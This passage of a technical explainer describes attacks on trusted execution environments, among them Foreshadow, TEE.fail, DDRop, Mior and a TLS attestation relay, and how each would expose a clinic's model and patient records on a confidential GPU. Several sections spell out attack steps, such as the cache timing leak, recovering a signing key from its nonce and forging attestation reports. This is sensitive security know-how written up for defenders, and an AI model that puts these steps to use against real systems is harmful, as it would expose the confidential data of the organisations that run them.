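The software in that TEE handles the clinic's data in plaintext and holds the keys for the link to the GPU, so an attacker who can read the TEE's memory doesn't need to attack the GPU. One who can forge the processor's attestation doesn't need a TEE, because the clinic will send its data to any machine that presents the right evidence.

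### Foreshadow and the end of SGX on desktops

In August 2018, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues published *Foreshadow*, which reads the contents of SGX enclaves. An attacker who controls the operating system needs neither physical access nor a bug in the enclave's code. The attack uses the L1 cache, a small, fast memory in each processor core that holds enclave data in plaintext:

1. The attacker gets the secret into the L1 cache, for example by making the processor reload the enclave's page.
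2. The attacker marks that page as absent in the page table and then tries to read it. The read has to fail, but the processor takes a moment to raise the error.
3. Meanwhile, it provisionally runs the next instructions with the secret from the L1 cache. SGX's own check doesn't stop this, because the address translation has already ended early.
4. These instructions use the secret byte to choose one of 256 entries in the attacker's own array. The processor then cancels their results, but the chosen entry stays in the cache.
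5. The attacker times a read of each entry. If entry 65 is much faster than the others, the secret byte is 65.

The researchers also extracted the key with which Intel's Quoting Enclave signs attestation evidence, so they could sign evidence for enclaves that did not exist. SGX signatures at the time hid which processor had made them, to protect users' privacy, so a key stolen from one machine cast doubt on the evidence from every SGX machine.

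Intel released microcode (low-level software for the processor) that clears the L1 cache when a program leaves an enclave. It also renewed the attestation keys so that customers could recognise updated processors.

Foreshadow breaks HIX's second axiom, that nobody outside an enclave can read its data. An attacker could use it to steal the shared key from the user enclave or the GPU enclave and decrypt everything in the bounce buffer. The attacker probably couldn't use it to read GPU memory over MMIO, because processors don't normally cache such accesses. The Core i7-6700 in the HIX prototype belongs to a generation that was vulnerable before Intel's update.

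Later attacks followed the same pattern. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable SGX machines still had a trusted attestation status in 2022, months after researchers had disclosed the flaws. The blog also reports that Intel removed SGX from consumer processors in 2021, with the 11th and 12th generations of Core. Rebuilding the HIX prototype today would require an old desktop or a server with a Xeon processor, which still has SGX.

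Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel increased encrypted memory in the server version of SGX from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte and gave up some protection in exchange. The larger memory would suit HIX, whose enclaves have to handle a model's weights. In theory, the weaker encryption matters less to HIX because its threat model excludes physical attacks.

Intel would also have to add HIX's instructions and checks to SGX, which it now offers only on servers, alongside TDX. TDX can already use TDISP to reserve a device for one virtual machine, but an ordinary GPU doesn't support TDISP and would still need something like HIX.

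### TEE.fail reads keys from encrypted memory

In 2025, Chuang and colleagues attacked server processors by placing an interposer on the connection to a memory module. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker also has to control the operating system.

The interposer captures only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who knows which ciphertext corresponds to which value can recognise the value when it reappears, without the key.

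The team used this against the enclave that certifies attestation keys on Intel machines. A server needs at least eight memory modules to use SGX and TDX, but the interposer could watch only one channel of one module. The team therefore worked out which addresses belong to that module and changed the operating system to place the enclave's relevant data there. They also emptied the caches to make the processor use main memory, and paused the enclave at the right moments.

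The enclave's signing method needs a new secret number, k, for each signature. To save time, the enclave prepares a table of intermediate values and processes k a few bits at a time, using each group to choose an entry. The attacker recognises the encrypted form of each chosen entry and so learns those bits. With 4-bit groups, for example, the table would have 16 entries, and observing 64 lookups would reveal a 256-bit k.

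Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key, d, from a single signature. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and for a message with the hash z they satisfy:

s = (z + r·d) / k, so d = (s·k − z) / r

All calculations are modulo a large prime. In a toy example modulo 11, with r = 2, s = 3, z = 6 and k = 4, the private key is (3 × 4 − 6) / 2 = 3.

With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any SGX or TDX report, and the machine it came from still had Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate". They then attacked dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running applications under TDX, and presented attestation evidence from an NVIDIA confidential GPU in a different computer as their own. A Jupyter notebook tool and a language-model chat interface both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

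The attack used attestation evidence from a genuine NVIDIA GPU, without breaking the chip or stealing its key. The failure was in the processor's evidence, which should have shown which virtual machine was using the GPU.

Protecting only the attestation enclave would not be enough, because the team also took a private key directly from another enclave. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, it extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's ciphertext hiding turned on. That feature only stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, and an interposer doesn't go through the hypervisor.

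Intel (2025) replied that such physical attacks are still out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

### DDRop makes old data look current

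Unlike TEE.fail, which only reads traffic on the memory connection, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) interferes with that traffic, using an interposer that makes the memory discard chosen writes. The interposer's parts cost $159, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The attack then runs entirely in software, from a host whose operating system or hypervisor the attacker controls.

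DDR5 memory checks each command for transmission errors and alerts the processor if it finds one. The interposer causes such an error in a write command and blocks the alert, so the memory module discards the write without the processor detecting it.

Encryption doesn't reveal this because it doesn't guarantee freshness, meaning that the data in memory is the latest version. Suppose the clinic's virtual machine keeps a counter of messages received from the GPU so that it can reject repeats. The counter goes from 41 to 42, but the interposer drops the write, so memory still contains the encrypted 41. When the processor later reads this value, it decrypts correctly because the key and address still match. The virtual machine would then accept message 42 a second time.

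To detect stale data, the processor needs a trusted record that changes with every write. A terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, far too many for the chip to store a version number for each. The original SGX kept version numbers in main memory and protected them with a tree of checks, with only the top of the tree on the chip, so stale data no longer matched the tree. But each memory access could then require several additional accesses, and the newer server designs left the tree out.

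De Meulemeester and colleagues used the gap to take over the page tables that TDX keeps for its virtual machines. The TDX module, which is trusted firmware, normally fills a new table with empty entries. The attacker first leaves suitable data in that memory, then drops the writes that should erase it. The old data decrypts into page-table entries of the attacker's choice, which let the attacker's virtual machine access any physical address.

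They demonstrated two uses:

- **Reading another customer's memory.** The attacker overwrites the victim's settings, including the bit that allows debugging. The settings use a different encryption key, so the new data decrypts to noise, and each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the bit. That takes two attempts on average. The host can then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the old settings. The victim's attestation status doesn't change.
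- **Forging a measurement.** The attacker starts a malicious virtual machine and replaces its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. The TDX module then issues a valid report with the false measurement.

TDX has an optional stronger mode that detects changes made under a different key. This mode stops the first attack but not the second, in which the attacker uses only their own virtual machine's key.

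For a confidential GPU, the first attack would expose the clinic's records in the virtual machine and the driver's keys for the GPU. In the second, the clinic would hand over the records itself. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system with an interposer. DDRop also works against AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. The researchers informed Intel and AMD in advance, but under the position the companies took on TEE.fail, attacks of this kind are also out of scope.

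### Misrouting traffic inside AMD processors

The ETH Zurich researchers' attacks on SEV-SNP need no interposer. AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips connected by a network called Infinity Fabric. According to XCA, the project's website, the BIOS and the hypervisor can configure this network, although SEV-SNP is designed to protect against both. AMD's security processor, which sets up the protection, relies on its reads and writes reaching the right destination.

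XCA's *Mior* (2026) misdirects those reads and writes to a PCIe device. At start-up, the security processor fills in the reverse map table, which records who owns each page of main memory. Mior sends part of this table to a graphics card the attacker controls. The researchers believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card's memory returns them correctly. Start-up finishes without an error, but part of the real table remains unset, including the entry that should protect the table itself.

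The hypervisor can then change the table freely. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the team turned on debugging in a protected virtual machine and read and changed its memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so its attestation reports described the harmless software.

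The team tested one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, and believes Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected. AMD lists corrected SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Mior in December.

Several related attacks also exploit the start-up of SEV-SNP or the traffic of the security processor:

- *RMPocalypse* (2025) attacked the same table on all three generations.
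- *Fabricked* (2026) found that the network checks its routes for devices before its routes for main memory. A false device route can therefore capture data on its way to memory. AMD has fixed this flaw, but Mior uses a different one.
- *BreakFAST* (2026) tricks the security processor into writing to components inside the chip, which lets the attacker reconfigure the network.
- XCA's *Staleus* (2026) makes the security processor ignore newer data in the other cores' caches and read old data from main memory. It creates the same problem as DDRop through software alone. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* confirms that the fourth and fifth generations of EPYC are affected.

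Skyfall, another 2026 attack, leaks data through timing instead of misrouting it. A team from ETH Zurich and Google made a virtual machine fail to start and recovered saved register values that the processor had left behind. They also recovered a disk-encryption key, though they had changed the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers.

Mior poses the same basic threat that HIX's lockdown addresses, in which the sender uses the right address but the network delivers to the wrong place. Mior acts on a different part of the route, diverting data meant for main memory, while HIX protects commands meant for the GPU.

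The routing settings that Mior changes can also be locked, but the BIOS controls whether they are, and the researchers used a modified BIOS that left them open. As in HIX, the security processor could lock the routes itself and check them before it writes the table. That would be harder than in HIX, because Infinity Fabric's settings are spread over dozens of components that affect each other.

The lockdown also wouldn't protect HIX against an attack like Mior. It protects a command's route only from the root complex onward, not between the processor core and the root complex. If hostile firmware could change that earlier part of the route, the command would never reach the registers that HIX has locked. Nobody has shown such an attack on the Intel processors for which Jang and colleagues designed HIX.

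### A connection that ends at the wrong machine

Attestation can fail even if nobody forges a report. The clinic connects to its server over TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and checks attestation evidence while setting up the connection. It needs to know that the evidence comes from the machine it is connecting to. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection and proved all of them insecure with ProVerif, a tool for checking security protocols.

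The relay attack involves three parties: the clinic, a genuine server with a TEE, and the attacker's machine, which has no TEE. The genuine server has a short-lived TLS key pair, and its attestation evidence identifies the public key. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the attacker has to obtain the private key.

1. The clinic tries to connect to the genuine server, but the attacker redirects the connection to their own machine.
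2. The clinic sends a fresh challenge, which the attacker's machine passes on to the genuine server.
3. The genuine server returns signed evidence with the challenge and its public key.
4. The attacker's machine forwards this evidence to the clinic. It uses the stolen private key to prove that it owns the public key in the evidence.
5. The clinic and the attacker's machine agree on keys for the connection with the Diffie-Hellman method. The clinic then encrypts its patient records with keys that the attacker knows.

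The signature, the software measurement and the challenge are all correct, but they describe a machine that isn't part of the connection.

The attacker must steal the short-lived key, which should never leave the TEE, and might be able to do so with Mior or TEE.fail. Sardar and colleagues also point to weak random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while indicating success, and software that relied on them might generate a predictable key.

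In a related attack, called diversion, the attacker redirects a connection from the intended server to another machine they have compromised. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes the attack to the protocol's focus on which software runs rather than where the server is.

The main remedy is to include in the evidence a value calculated from the secret shared by the two ends of the connection. Suppose the clinic and the attacker's machine share the secret 81, while the attacker's machine and the genuine server share 37. The genuine server's evidence then contains a value calculated from 37, but the clinic expects one calculated from 81 and rejects the evidence. The attacker can't change the value without invalidating the signature.

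This shared secret is fully available only after the two sides have set up the connection, so Sardar and colleagues recommend moving attestation to that point. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another method, TL-SLatch, which attests that the server's contribution to the current key exchange comes from inside the TEE and still checks the server's identity separately.

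Vendors have begun to respond. Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, published a security advisory in March 2026 for the flaw, which received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In September, the software company Privasys switched to attestation after connection set-up. That month, Sardar and colleagues still listed Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system as vulnerable.

### A forged processor report with a genuine GPU report

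Suppose the clinic wants to run its language model in a TDX virtual machine with an H100. The attacker has a TDX signing key stolen with TEE.fail, an ordinary server without a TEE, and control of a second machine with a genuine H100 in confidential mode.

The clinic sends a fresh challenge. The attacker's server writes a TDX report with this challenge, the measurement the clinic expects and a public key of the attacker's own, and signs it with the stolen key. It forwards the challenge to the second machine, where the H100 produces a genuine report. The clinic receives both and checks them itself:

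| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the processor report's signature valid? | Yes, because the stolen key has a valid Intel certificate |
| Does the measurement match the clinic's software? | Yes, the attacker copied the expected value |
| Do both reports contain the fresh challenge? | Yes |
| Are the GPU's signature and firmware correct? | Yes, the GPU is genuine |
| Do both reports name the same session between driver and GPU? | Yes, the attacker can copy the GPU's value into the forged report |
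| Has Intel revoked the signing key? | No, unless Intel has learned of the theft |
| Does the processor belong to a known server in a trusted data centre? | No, if the key came from a machine elsewhere |

The clinic would send its model weights and patient records to an ordinary program on the attacker's server. It would wrongly believe that its software was running in a protected virtual machine, that this virtual machine shared keys with the H100 and that nobody else could read the model. The attacker could run the model on an unprotected GPU and return normal answers to the clinic. The H100 might never receive any of the data.

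The fifth check would expose a GPU report from another machine if the processor report were genuine, because an honest virtual machine would identify its own session. The check fails here because the attacker can write anything into the forged processor report. The remedy against relay attacks fails for the same reason, since the attacker knows the secret of their own connection to the clinic and can include the right value.

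Only the last check reveals the fraud before Intel revokes the key. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only specific processors they know are in secure locations. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding signed evidence of the data centre to the TEE's report. Some of this evidence already exists. According to Rezabek (2026), Google signs certificates for the virtual TPMs in its cloud. The clinic then has to trust the cloud company to keep its servers physically secure and to issue correct certificates. The clinic also needs a reliable list of processor identities, and participants in the discussion of Sardar and colleagues' work have asked where customers would get one.

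This check would not stop an attacker inside the trusted data centre. A technician could attach DDRop to a server on the list and start a malicious virtual machine with a forged measurement. The processor would sign the report with its own key, and the processor's identity would be on the list.
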